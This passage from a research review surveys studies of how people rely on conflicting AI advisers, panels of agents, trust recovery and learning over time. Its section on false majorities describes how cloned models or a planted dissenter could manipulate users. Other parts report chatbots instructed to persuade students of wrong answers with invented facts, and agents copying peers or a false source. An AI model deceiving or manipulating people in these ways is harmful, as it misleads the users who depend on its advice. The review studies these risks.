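| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Appropriate reliance, which the researchers define as making a correct decision, rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when people saw all the verdicts and explanations. The separate verdicts alone added only 1.3 percentage points, and their effect, averaged across conditions with and without explanations, was not statistically significant. The explanations had a small but statistically significant effect.

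The improvement came from people following the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Between the first and last rows, following more correct advice raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, and following more wrong advice lowered it by 2.1. People did not get better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, and the same changes would have lowered accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time. Even the most successful group did worse than someone who accepted every overall verdict, who would have been right on 75% of the cars.

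With the cars, seeing the separate verdicts agree raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 71% to 80%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 38% to 25%. Seeing the verdicts conflict changed neither figure by more than one percentage point. The film reviews showed the reverse pattern, in which contradiction made people follow the AI less but agreement did not make them follow it more.

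The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Disagreement therefore didn't make an error more likely, and people were right not to follow the AI less because of it. But they were mistaken to find agreement reassuring, because in this set of cars it was no evidence that the overall verdict was right. The separate verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share an error.

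People rejected more wrong verdicts on cars where the assessments conflicted, but they also did so when the interface hid the conflict. Those cars may have looked more doubtful. With only eight wrong verdicts of each kind in the set, the difference could also be due to chance.

The form of the advice may explain why conflict mattered for the film reviews but not for the cars. Participants who saw a second film verdict had to settle the disagreement themselves, while the car system gave an overall verdict that seemed to have settled it already. The explanations may not have helped because each one gave reasons for its own verdict without addressing why another assessment had reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers suggest explaining the conflict itself and telling people how often such conflicts accompany errors, but they have not yet tested either idea.

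## Decisions made with panels of three or more AI advisers

When two advisers disagree on a yes-or-no question, a third breaks the tie, and people may follow the resulting majority for two reasons. They may take it as evidence, because several advisers are more likely to be right than one. Or they may feel pressure to go along with the group, which an ideal user would ignore. Psychologists call the first informational influence and the second normative influence, a distinction that *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) traces to Deutsch and Gerard.

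### Telling evidence from pressure

The best-known demonstration of social pressure is Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which volunteers compared the lengths of lines after actors posing as other participants had all given the same wrong answer. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives the volunteers' error rates as 2.8% against one opponent, 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three, by which point conformity had reached its full effect. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5% when one other person disagreed with the group. The right answer was easy to see, so social pressure probably explains most of the conformity, although some volunteers may have doubted what they saw.

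Researchers have several ways to separate the influence of pressure from that of evidence. They can let people answer in private, which should weaken the pressure but not the evidence. They can keep the arguments the same and change only how many advisers present them. Or they can ask people how much pressure they felt and how competent the advisers seemed, then check which rating is associated with changed answers. None of these methods is perfect. For example, someone who hears five advisers repeat one argument may feel no pressure but wrongly think there is more evidence for it.

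Studies of whether groups of robots can exert social pressure have had mixed results. Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) note in *Humans Conform to Robots* that earlier attempts to repeat Asch's experiment with groups of robots found no conformity. Later work did find it. *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots* (Salomons, Sebo and colleagues, 2021) reports both normative influence (going along to fit in) and informational influence (treating the robots' answers as evidence). These results may not carry over to chatbots, which have no physical presence.

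### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba ran the most detailed experiment on panels of AI advisers. Of their 348 participants, 260 saw one, three or five advisers, each 70% accurate. Each person did only one of three tasks: the income task described earlier, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or predicting whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again. This left 26 to 32 people in each group.

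In two of the tasks, decisions were more accurate with three advisers than with one. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one, a gain of about one and a half cases out of 50. In the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. Panel size had no significant effect on accuracy in the reoffending task. Accuracy was not significantly higher with five advisers than with one in any task, though the difference in the dating task was close to significant (p = 0.064).

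Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that small panels improve decisions and larger ones add nothing. The improvement from small panels is a reasonable conclusion for two of the tasks. It is less certain that larger panels add nothing, because they also report no significant difference between three advisers and five, and a gain of one or two percentage points could easily go undetected in groups of about 30 people.

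The two extra advisers also had little to add, even for an ideal user, because the advisers shared many of their errors. In the income task with three advisers, people's final answers matched the majority in 97% of unanimous cases, 73% of split cases and 89% of all cases, so about two-thirds of the cases must have been unanimous. Independent advisers with 70% accuracy would be unanimous in only 37% of cases, which implies that the errors had a correlation of roughly 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.4 for the reoffending task and 0.3 for the dating task. At a correlation of 0.5, three advisers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and five are equivalent to only 1.7.

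### How people responded to the vote

The number of advisers had little effect on how much people relied on them overall, but the way the panel split had a large effect. The last three columns below show how often people switched to the majority's answer after starting with the opposite one. The second and third columns show how often a majority would be right if all advisers were 70% accurate and made independent errors, and if, as in the earlier illustration, half the cases were easy (90% accuracy) and half were hard (50%).

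| Votes for and against | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, easy and hard cases | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 99% | 95% | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 3 to 0 | 93% | 87% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4 to 1 | 93% | 76% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| One adviser | 70% | 70% | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2 to 1 | 70% | 61% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3 to 2 | 70% | 55% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

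In the income task, people switched to a single adviser's answer 54% of the time, but to the answer of a 3 to 2 majority only 30% of the time. If the advisers' errors were independent, this would be a clear mistake, because a 3 to 2 majority would deserve as much weight as a single adviser.

The errors were correlated, so a narrow split is a sign of a hard question. The switching rates fall in almost the same order as the third column, with one tiny exception in the dating task, so people seem to have ranked the votes sensibly. The third column comes from an invented mix of cases, so it can't show that they switched the right amount.

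People's accuracy improved after 4 to 1 advice in all three tasks but did not significantly improve after 3 to 2 advice in any. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that the near-even split caused confusion and hesitation, and some participants did complain of confusion when advisers disagreed. However, a majority that is right only 55% of the time provides little useful information, so even an ideal user might not have improved much.

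### Were the split cases harder?

The advisers' own predictions, not the researchers, determined which cases split the panel, so people's reactions may partly reflect the cases themselves rather than the disagreement.

Split cases were probably harder than unanimous ones in the income and dating tasks, because participants were less confident about them before seeing any advice. In the income task with three advisers, initial confidence averaged 3.47 on a scale from 0 to 6 for cases that turned out to be split and 3.90 for cases that turned out to be unanimous. In the dating task, the averages were 3.58 and 3.86.

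That makes it risky to compare accuracy between unanimous and split cases, but it is a weaker explanation for the drop in switching, since people who are less sure of their own answer would normally take advice more readily. In the reoffending task, initial confidence was nearly the same for both kinds of case (3.66 and 3.69), yet people switched half as often when the panel split, so the votes themselves almost certainly affected switching. A cleaner experiment would show everyone the same case and randomly vary how the panel divides.

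Confidence after the advice also depended on how much the advisers agreed. Unanimous panels of five raised it by 0.34 to 0.49 points. A 3 to 2 split lowered it by 0.62 points for income and 0.41 for reoffending, but did not change it significantly for dating. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that even a single dissenter can make people more cautious. This is consistent with their results for panels of three, where one dissenter means a 2 to 1 split. With five advisers, though, a single dissenter stopped confidence from rising but did not lower it.

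### The effect of a single dissenter

When one of five advisers dissented, switching fell from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task. The fall from 88% to 74% in the income task was not statistically significant. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views because dissent relieves the pressure to conform.

Less switching doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. In the reoffending task, relative AI reliance fell from 0.68 with a unanimous panel of five to 0.35 with one dissenter, so people rejected correct advice far more often. Relative self-reliance was 0.58 and 0.50 respectively, which gives no sign that they also resisted wrong advice more often. When people initially disagreed with the majority, their final answer was right 67% of the time with a unanimous panel and 37% with one dissenter. The cases may have differed in difficulty, but these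 figures don't support adding dissenters.

Dissent among three advisers had both a benefit and a drawback, much as second opinions did. In the income task, a 2 to 1 split raised relative self-reliance from 0.21 to 0.60 and lowered relative AI reliance from 0.90 to 0.46. The other two tasks showed smaller changes in the same directions.

### Is following a unanimous panel over-reliance?

Tsuchiya and Baba describe people's response to unanimous panels as over-reliance. But the unanimous panels of five were highly accurate overall, so a user with no other information should have followed them, even though this meant accepting some wrong answers.

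But participants also had their own first answer to consider. In the income task, those who initially disagreed with a unanimous panel of five switched 88% of the time, and their final answers were right 56% of the time. Since they kept their own answer in 12% of these cases, the panel must have been right in between 44% and 68% of them. So the panel, though highly accurate in general, was much less reliable when it contradicted the participant.

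When the unanimous panel was wrong and participants had started with the right answer, they kept it only 20% of the time, which supports the researchers' concern, at least for the income task. The estimate is rough because people seldom disagreed with unanimous panels and each person contributed few such cases. The panel may still have been right more often than not, so this result doesn't show that people should usually have kept their own answers.

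### Did the panels exert pressure?

Participants rated the pressure they felt from the AI on a scale from 0 to 6. Average ratings ranged from 1.10 to 1.59 in groups with three or five advisers and from 1.20 to 1.36 in groups with one. Panels therefore created little more pressure than a single adviser, at least as far as people noticed.

Tsuchiya and Baba also tested whether people who felt more pressure switched more often. Among the six groups with panels, the correlation was significant (0.42) only in the group that saw five advisers on the reoffending task. In two groups, switching was significantly correlated with how intelligent people thought the AI was. With twelve tests in all, two for each group, the chance of at least one significant result by luck alone was almost even, so the evidence for pressure is weak.

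Comments suggest that both influences affected some people. One participant treated the majority as evidence, writing that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Another found that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring". Tsuchiya and Baba add that accuracy would have risen steadily with panel size if people had only been counting votes. That argument is weak because counting votes improves accuracy little when advisers make the same errors.

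In a second experiment, 88 new participants saw three advisers with photographs of faces, human names and a conversational tone. A separate check with 61 people confirmed that these features made the advisers seem much more human. If social pressure were an important cause of switching, human-like advisers might increase it. Neither accuracy nor reliance differed significantly from the results for people who had seen three plain advisers. The switching rates were 63% and 64% for income, 41% and 40% for reoffending, and 52% and 45% for dating. Groups of about 30 are too small to rule out a modest effect, particularly in the dating task.

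Human-like presentation made people feel more in charge of their decisions in the income task and find the advisers more useful in the dating task. Neither change detectably improved their decisions.

### Groups of AI agents and questions of opinion

Pressure may matter more when a question has no correct answer. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss whether self-driving cars should be allowed on roads and whether violent video games promote violence in young people. Each participant talked to one, three or five AI agents, which all took the same side. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. They made the same scripted main arguments regardless of how many agents there were.

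When the agents disagreed with the participant, opinions on a six-point scale moved an average of 0.51 points towards three agents and 0.16 points away from a single agent. Five agents did not move people significantly more than one. Song and colleagues suggest that five opponents felt coercive and provoked resistance. That is possible, but the share of people who reported some change of opinion rose with the number of agents, from 18% with one to 29% with three and 37% with five. With about 30 people per group, the weaker result for five may be due to chance.

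Participants who faced three or five opposing agents felt more pressure to agree than those who faced one (about 3.8 against 2.9 out of 7), but their scores for informational influence did not differ significantly. Song and colleagues conclude that groups of agents influence people through pressure rather than evidence, because people see several AI agents as repetitions of one system. However, one of the questions for informational influence asked whether the agents' opinion had influenced the participant's decision, and someone who had yielded to pressure could also say yes. The discussion's host, another AI agent, also pointed out when the other agents agreed with each other. One participant said this had briefly made them feel "like an outsider". A panel that only listed its answers might create less pressure.

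In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) randomly assigned how a group of AI agents divided, so splits were not more likely on harder questions. Their 127 participants discussed one factual statement and one question of values with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds. In the first condition, all three agents opposed the participant. In the second, one opposed the participant and two supported them. The third began the same way, but the two supporters switched to opposing the participant in the third and fourth rounds.

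On factual statements, unanimous opposition from the agents changed people's opinions fastest and most, while a single opponent changed them least. A companion paper, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), reports medium to large standardised differences, from 0.68 to 1.06, between unanimous opposition and opposition that spread gradually. On questions of values, how the agents divided made little difference. This suggests that people use a majority mainly as evidence about facts. It doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, who compared three agents with one.

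Two features of the experiment limit that conclusion. The opinion measure counted movement in either direction, and some participants became more convinced of their original view after checking the agents' claims. When only one agent opposed the participant, the other two supported them, so the result combines the effects of less opposition and more support. In Asch's experiment, by contrast, the dissenter weakened a majority that was against the participant.

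People were more confident when opposition spread gradually than when they had one constant opponent (a standardised difference of 0.77). Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence, even without new evidence. Other participants became suspicious when agents changed sides without explaining why, and some dismissed supportive agents as "yes-men".

People may also adopt a group's views without being persuaded by them. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants resisted wording they thought came from AI, but tended to adopt wording close to the group's norm. As the share of AI agents rose, the agents' wording moved closer to that norm. The researchers conclude that people may have conformed to what had become common in the group more than they endorsed it.

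### False majorities

Running five copies of one model costs little, so a company or political campaign could create a majority that adds no evidence beyond a single copy's answer. Suppose it presents five identical copies of a 70% accurate adviser under different names. Their shared answer is still right 70% of the time, but a user who believed the copies were independent would think it was 99% likely to be right.

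The experiments suggest that many people would be vulnerable to agreement between copies of one model. In Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks, people switched 22 to 34 percentage points more often for unanimous panels of five than for one adviser. Copies might have a smaller effect, because the unanimous cases may have been easier and identical explanations could reveal the copying. But in the used-car experiment, seeing two matching verdicts from the same model made people catch fewer errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also cites earlier research in which people took agreement between related sources as extra evidence, despite instructions to count only independent ones.

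A manipulator could also add a false dissenter to get users to reject a correct answer, and might not need to outvote the other advisers. If people respond as they did in the reoffending and dating tasks, a single dissenter could make them much less willing to follow a correct majority.

False majorities can also arise by accident. If advisers read each other's answers before giving their own, some may copy the group. The twelve models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* gave in to unanimous peers 13.3% of the time on average. One dissenting peer did not reduce this rate, although it did reduce conformity among Asch's volunteers. Lee and Lee warn that several agents could repeat one agent's false source until the claim seems well supported.

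One proposal is to show users whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and to prevent agents from changing their position without evidence from outside the group. These measures address the right problem, but users would still have to judge how much a shared source matters. A label such as "different models" could mislead them, because models from different developers share many errors.

One working system avoids some of these problems by limiting when a person sees the vote. In *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 separately advised on which idea to try next in a research project and whether to keep changes to its code. The majority normally decided, but when the models disagreed about the direction to take, a scientist read their reasons and made the decision. This focuses the scientist's time on disagreements, but nobody reviews unanimous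 decisions, so errors that all three models share go unchecked.

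## How the effects change with practice and whether they last

Most of the experiments described so far cover a person's first hour or less with a set of AI advisers. With practice, people may learn which adviser to believe, so disagreements that lower their accuracy at first could become harmless. How quickly they learn depends mainly on whether they find out the right answers.

### The early dip

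Suppose two advisers answer yes-or-no questions and make independent errors. One is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. They disagree on 44% of questions (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6). The better adviser is right in 32 of every 44 disagreements, or 73%.

Someone who always follows the better adviser is right on 80% of questions, but a new user doesn't know which adviser that is. If they accept the answers the advisers agree on and choose at random when they conflict, they are right on 70% of questions (48% where the advisers agree and 22% where they conflict). Until they learn which adviser to believe, consulting both therefore lowers accuracy by ten percentage points for people who had relied on the better adviser alone, and raises it by ten for people who had relied on the worse one.

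Users can learn which adviser is better only when the advisers disagree and the users then find out the right answer. When the advisers agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the result doesn't show which is better.

Suppose the user knows the two accuracy rates but not which adviser has which, and starts at even odds. Each conflict an adviser wins multiplies the odds that it is the more accurate one by 32/12, or 8/3. Once one adviser leads by three wins, the odds are (8/3)³, or about 19 to 1, and the user is about 95% sure which is better. Reaching that lead takes about six conflicts on average, or 13 to 14 decisions with feedback.

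The dip is therefore brief for an ideal learner. A user who follows whichever adviser is ahead, and chooses at random when they are level, loses less than one correct decision in total before one adviser leads by three. But about one user in 20 will settle on the wrong adviser and lose 20 points of accuracy until they notice.

Learning takes longer when both advisers are good:

| Accuracy of the two advisers | Error correlation | Conflicts | Better adviser right in a conflict | Correct if choosing at random | Decisions needed to be 95% sure |
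|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 0 | 44% | 73% | 70% | 13–14 |
| 95% and 90% | 0 | 14% | 68% | 92.5% | 72 |
| 95% and 90% | 0.5 | 7.5% | 84% | 92.5% | 37 |

With the stronger advisers, choosing at random scores only 2.5 points lower than following the better one, so slow learning matters less. Shared errors speed up learning in this example because, although they make conflicts rarer, the weaker adviser is wrong in a larger share of the conflicts that remain.

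Real users will probably need more decisions than this, because they don't know the advisers' accuracy rates in advance and few keep count of how often each one is right. One adviser may also be better at law and the other at medicine, so a user would have to learn which is more accurate on each subject separately.

Without feedback, users cannot learn from conflicts in this way, because a conflict shows only that one adviser is wrong, not which one. They can use their own judgement instead, but it is a rough and slow substitute. Someone who is right 64% of the time, independently of the advisers, would side with the better adviser in 56% of conflicts. In the first example, they would need about 195 decisions to be 95% sure which adviser is better.

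### Practice in the trivia tournaments

The most direct evidence on learning to handle conflicting AI advisers comes from two trivia tournaments, one in person and one online. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) brought together 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 23 experienced players in nine teams. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, so most were much weaker than today's leading models.

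Each team played with two agents at a time. On bonus questions, the players agreed on an answer, then saw each agent's answer, confidence score and explanation, and then gave a final answer. Nicknames such as "Magicarp" hid which models the agents used, so players had to judge the agents by their performance.

Overall, the teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers and 59.4% for a randomly chosen agent. Always picking a correct agent when there was one would have given the right answer only 77.6% of the time.

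Gor and colleagues also report that teams improved. Discernment, or how often a team picked the right agent when the two disagreed, rose from 27.1% to 75.0% across rounds. The error rate on bonus questions fell from 28% to 18%.

The discernment figures seem to cover only the hardest questions, where teams improved most. Across all questions, teams that did not know the answer picked the right agent 83.3% of the time, which is higher than either discernment figure. The figures for inaccuracies appear to cover bonus questions of every difficulty. But teams got 18.3% of final answers wrong across the tournaments, so if this is the same measure, they must have done better in some middle rounds than in the last one, and inaccuracies did not fall steadily.

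The starting point of 27.1% is also odd, because choosing between two agents at random would give 50%. Teams may often have kept their own wrong answer. A team that adopted a randomly chosen agent's answer in 54% of such cases would score 27%. Teams adopted correct AI answers more often in later rounds, so part of the rise may reflect greater willingness to use the agents, but that alone can't explain a score of 75%.

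Changes in theme could explain some of the improvement. The organisers gave each game's questions a theme, such as music or spatial reasoning, chosen to exploit known weaknesses of people or AI. If the agents' mistakes were harder to spot in the early themes, discernment would have risen without anyone learning anything.

Teams also picked new agents before each round or game. Their choices roughly matched how well the agents performed, with a rank correlation of 0.76 in the in-person tournament and 0.57 online, though the online figure was not statistically significant. Learning to pick better teammates is useful, but later conflicts then involved different pairs of agents, and a pair with one clearly stronger agent would be easier to judge.

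The study also had just nine teams, so each round can have produced only a limited number of hard questions on which the agents disagreed and one was right. It is unclear how long the learning took, because Gor and colleagues mention seven rounds in one place and four rounds, in sessions of about two hours, in another. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. A better test would keep the same two agents throughout and randomise the order of the questions.

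### What the teams learned

In the worked example, users learn by keeping track of which adviser wins. The trivia players seem to have relied much more on their own knowledge of the subject. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams chose as they did. The table covers 307 revised answers, excluding cases where the agents agreed on the answer the team adopted or where no available answer was right.

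| Main reason for the choice | Choices | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge of the subject | 231 | 91% |
| An agent's explanation | 30 | 83% |
| No clear reason | 22 | 50% |
| An agent's reputation | 13 | 69% |
| An agent's confidence score | 11 | 55% |

Players may have considered reputations without mentioning them, especially when picking agents. Even so, the behavior of such knowledgeable experts is a poor guide to how people behave when they ask two chatbots a question because they have no idea of the answer. Those people would depend more on explanations and reputations, and might learn more slowly.

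Players could also act on an agent's record by muting the agent for the rest of the game. They had this option because an agent could answer quick-fire questions without asking the team, and a wrong answer lost the team points. Recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of muting. Eight of the nine teams benefited from muting, and they achieved 79% of the largest possible gain. But 73% of the mutings came later than was ideal, often after the agent had lost the team points.

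### When an agent backs a wrong answer

Gor and colleagues report that teams switched answers 82% of the time when both agents gave the same correct answer, but only 45% of the time when the agents disagreed, even if one was right. This gap is hard to reconcile with the results for teams that began with a wrong answer. Those teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 0.7% of cases when the agents agreed and 6.2% when they disagreed. Disagreement again went with less use of AI advice, but the low failure rates suggest that it rarely stopped a team from taking good advice it needed.

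Disagreement was much more harmful when one agent gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other was right. Teams then missed the correct answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). Confident teams missed it in 17 of 21 cases and unsure teams in 3 of 10. When neither agent gave the team's wrong answer, teams missed the correct one only 2% of the time. The 31 cases made up about 3% of the opportunities to take correct advice but accounted for about half of the misses.

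Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but sticking with a confirmed answer was usually sensible. Their counts imply that when exactly one agent backed the team, the team was right in 183 cases and wrong in the 31 above. Trivia questions have many possible answers, so two parties who independently give the same one are probably right. There are too few cases to show whether teams got better at spotting when a confirmed answer was wrong.

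### Learning when an adviser fails

Users can also learn which kinds of question an adviser gets wrong, and researchers call this knowledge a mental model of the AI. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a game to study how people form these models. In the game, an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective.

Online workers could accept Marvin's verdict or ask for the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and asking earned nothing. The researchers assigned the defects at random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves, only to predict when Marvin would fail. If Marvin was right 80% of the time, accepting every verdict earned nothing on average, while accepting only the correct ones earned 3.2 cents a round.

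Workers lost the most money at the beginning and came closer to the ideal strategy as they played. Progress could be uneven. The AI adviser, Marvin, failed on small circles, but one worker first learned to distrust it only on small red ones, then lost money on small blue ones, and after about 45 rounds learned to distrust it on both. People did better when Marvin's errors followed one simple pattern than when they followed two, and generally did worse when the objects had more visible features.

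The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, but this may also have removed slow learners. Marvin's failures were also far more regular than a chatbot's, so a user who sees a chatbot get a date wrong may have no obvious feature like "small circle" to watch for next time. People may also generalise too far, since *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that users can carry expectations from one task to a substantially different one.

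### When an update undoes the learning

A mental model of an adviser is useful only while the adviser keeps making the same kinds of mistakes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. A new version raises the AI's overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but makes mistakes on elderly patients, so the doctor may make worse decisions with it.

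An experiment using the Marvin game raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% after 75 of 150 rounds. For some workers, the new version made errors only where the old one had. For others, it made errors on objects that the old version had judged correctly. Workers who faced these new errors scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate version, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again. Their performance dipped, as it had at the start of the game, and then stabilised.

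New errors of this kind may be common. When a team retrained simple models for predicting crime, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, the new versions were more accurate but kept only 40% to 76% of the old versions' correct answers. The researchers had increased the training data from 200 examples to 5,000, a much bigger change than many updates involve.

Updates are a particular problem for users who judge two advisers by their long-term records. Suppose an update swaps the accuracy of the 80% and 60% advisers in the worked example. Over 100 earlier decisions, the adviser that used to be better would have given about 20 more correct answers than the other. A user who gives old and new results equal weight would need about another 100 decisions with feedback before that lead disappeared. Counting only recent results would reveal the change sooner, but would also make the user more likely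 to switch advisers because of a run of bad luck.

Later research suggests people often miss such changes. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study in which users often kept trusting an AI after an update had made it worse. It also cites evidence that telling people about an update can help repair trust after failures. A notice is useful if it prompts people to check the AI's answers again, but it could also restore trust that the new version doesn't deserve.

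### How slowly trust recovers

The Marvin workers recovered from the update fairly quickly, but people can remain cautious long after an AI starts performing well again. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. They bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right, then learned whether it was. The AI was normally right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right.

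For one group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers after the tenth question, then returned to normal. Afterwards, these participants bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such errors. They judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time and earned about 4.0 cents a question, compared with 89% and 5.2 cents in the other group. When the AI instead gave five correct answers with low confidence, participants lost less trust.

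A second experiment varied the number of confident errors and compared people's bets and judgements up to question 40 with those afterwards:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
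| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five or more errors, people became better at telling when the AI was right, but their bets hardly rose. This suggests that judgement can recover before trust does. Their excess caution cost them money. A winning bet gained as much as a losing bet lost, so the most profitable strategy was to bet the full 10 cents whenever they were more likely to be right than wrong.

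The average session lasted under seven minutes, so "slow" here means over a few minutes. A person who returns to a chatbot days later may have forgotten the errors or remember only the worst one. Participants also had only one adviser. With a second, they might have switched to it and missed the evidence that the first had recovered.

The timing of an error also affects trust. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified as harmful or safe. The AI made at most one mistake, a false alarm. Average trust afterwards was 3.11 out of 5 if the mistake came first, 3.01 if it came last, and 2.72 if it was last and serious. One participant who saw an early mistake said the AI "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

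The small difference between mistakes made first and mistakes made last could be partly due to memory, because people rated the AI immediately after the final image. But a run of good answers seems to restore some of the trust lost through an early mistake, at least when little is at stake. People who imagined they were checking for military threats were less forgiving.

### Following an assistant that is always wrong

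People who got feedback in these experiments lost trust in an AI after a few bad answers, but people who get none may never lose it. In the experiments mentioned earlier, Jones and colleagues let a chatbot build up a record over four conversations, then tested whether it could change a student's mind in a fifth.

In the third experiment, the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, which the student had already answered correctly and with great confidence. Among students who had been told the correct answers to the earlier questions, a chatbot that had been right on all of them persuaded 67%, and one that had been wrong on all of them persuaded 21%. Among students who had not been told the answers, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded at least as large a share as the one that had always been right.

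Feedback protected students from a bad adviser, but an adviser's good record made them more vulnerable to its rare mistakes. Two-thirds of the students gave up a correct answer they had been confident in because a previously reliable chatbot argued against it. A second adviser could help in that situation if it hadn't made the same mistake.

Even with feedback, students could be slow to give up on a bad adviser. In the first experiment, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded 56% of students in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In the fifth conversation, which covered a question the student was unsure about, it still persuaded 61%. When students got no feedback, chatbots that had been always right, half right and always wrong persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of them on such questions, respectively.

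The results also suggest that people start with high trust in AI and then lose it, rather than building trust from a low level. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before GPT-5 had a track record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. After a perfect record, it persuaded 90%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These findings seem to conflict with *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, where people valued the more accurate advisers even without feedback. Those people could use agreement with their own answers as a clue to an adviser's accuracy. Jones and colleagues removed that clue. For each student, they chose two questions the student had got right and two the student had got wrong, and they made every chatbot agree with the student on exactly two of the four.

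Students noticed some of the false claims. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, where nobody got feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded 53% of the students who disagreed with it, compared with 83% for the always-right one. Students also rated the always-wrong chatbot as making more mistakes, but they didn't become more sceptical of its later answers. They seem to have rejected individual claims without concluding that the chatbot was unreliable.

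The experiments probably exaggerate the danger from ordinary chatbots, because the researchers instructed the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to invent facts. Students also could not look anything up or ask a second chatbot, either of which might have exposed a false claim.

### Studies lasting weeks or months

In most longer studies, participants used one AI system or answered questions about AI in general. None of those described here tested repeated conflicts between several AI advisers, so they can show how trust and habits develop but not whether people get used to disagreement.

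*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) is the closest in design. It recruited 139 users of AI companions for a four-week study in which each participant also talked to a second chatbot, built by the researchers on GPT-4.1. Comparing responses to the two can show whether a relationship with a new chatbot comes to resemble an established one. But the chatbots offered company, and participants did not have to choose between conflicting answers.

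Some of the best evidence from real decisions comes from gig drivers. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers in four US cities a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. Drivers used it on seven days within two weeks and could compare each estimate with what they actually earned. They trusted the tool more when they felt they had earned at least as much as it predicted, and their trust generally rose from day to day.

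Most of that rise came on days when drivers earned less than the estimate. According to the statistical model, falling short initially lowered trust by about half a point on a five-point scale, but this effect had disappeared by about the fifth day. Drivers may have grown used to the tool's errors and come to expect some variation. Or the dissatisfied drivers may have left, since only 33 of the 51 finished. If people become more tolerant of one adviser's errors, they might also worry less when two advisers disagree, but this is a guess.

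Ratings of AI rose in other studies too. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session, regardless of how the researchers had personalised it. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants in a three-wave survey rated AI as more reliable over time but became more cautious about how securely it handled their data. Part of the increase in perceived reliability could be accurate, because the models may have improved between waves.

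*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time while still recognising that it was imperfect. It also describes research on chess players, who improved or stagnated depending on how they used an AI's feedback. Practice with an AI may therefore affect two people differently even if they trust it equally.

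These studies provide less evidence on whether vigilance fades. In the flight-simulator experiment, complacency set in within about 20 minutes when the automated system's reliability stayed constant, but a month of occasional chatbot use is quite different. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) analysed people's conversations with an AI about misinformation at the start of a month, after two weeks and after four. Expressions of agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while signs of independent thinking stayed near 7%.

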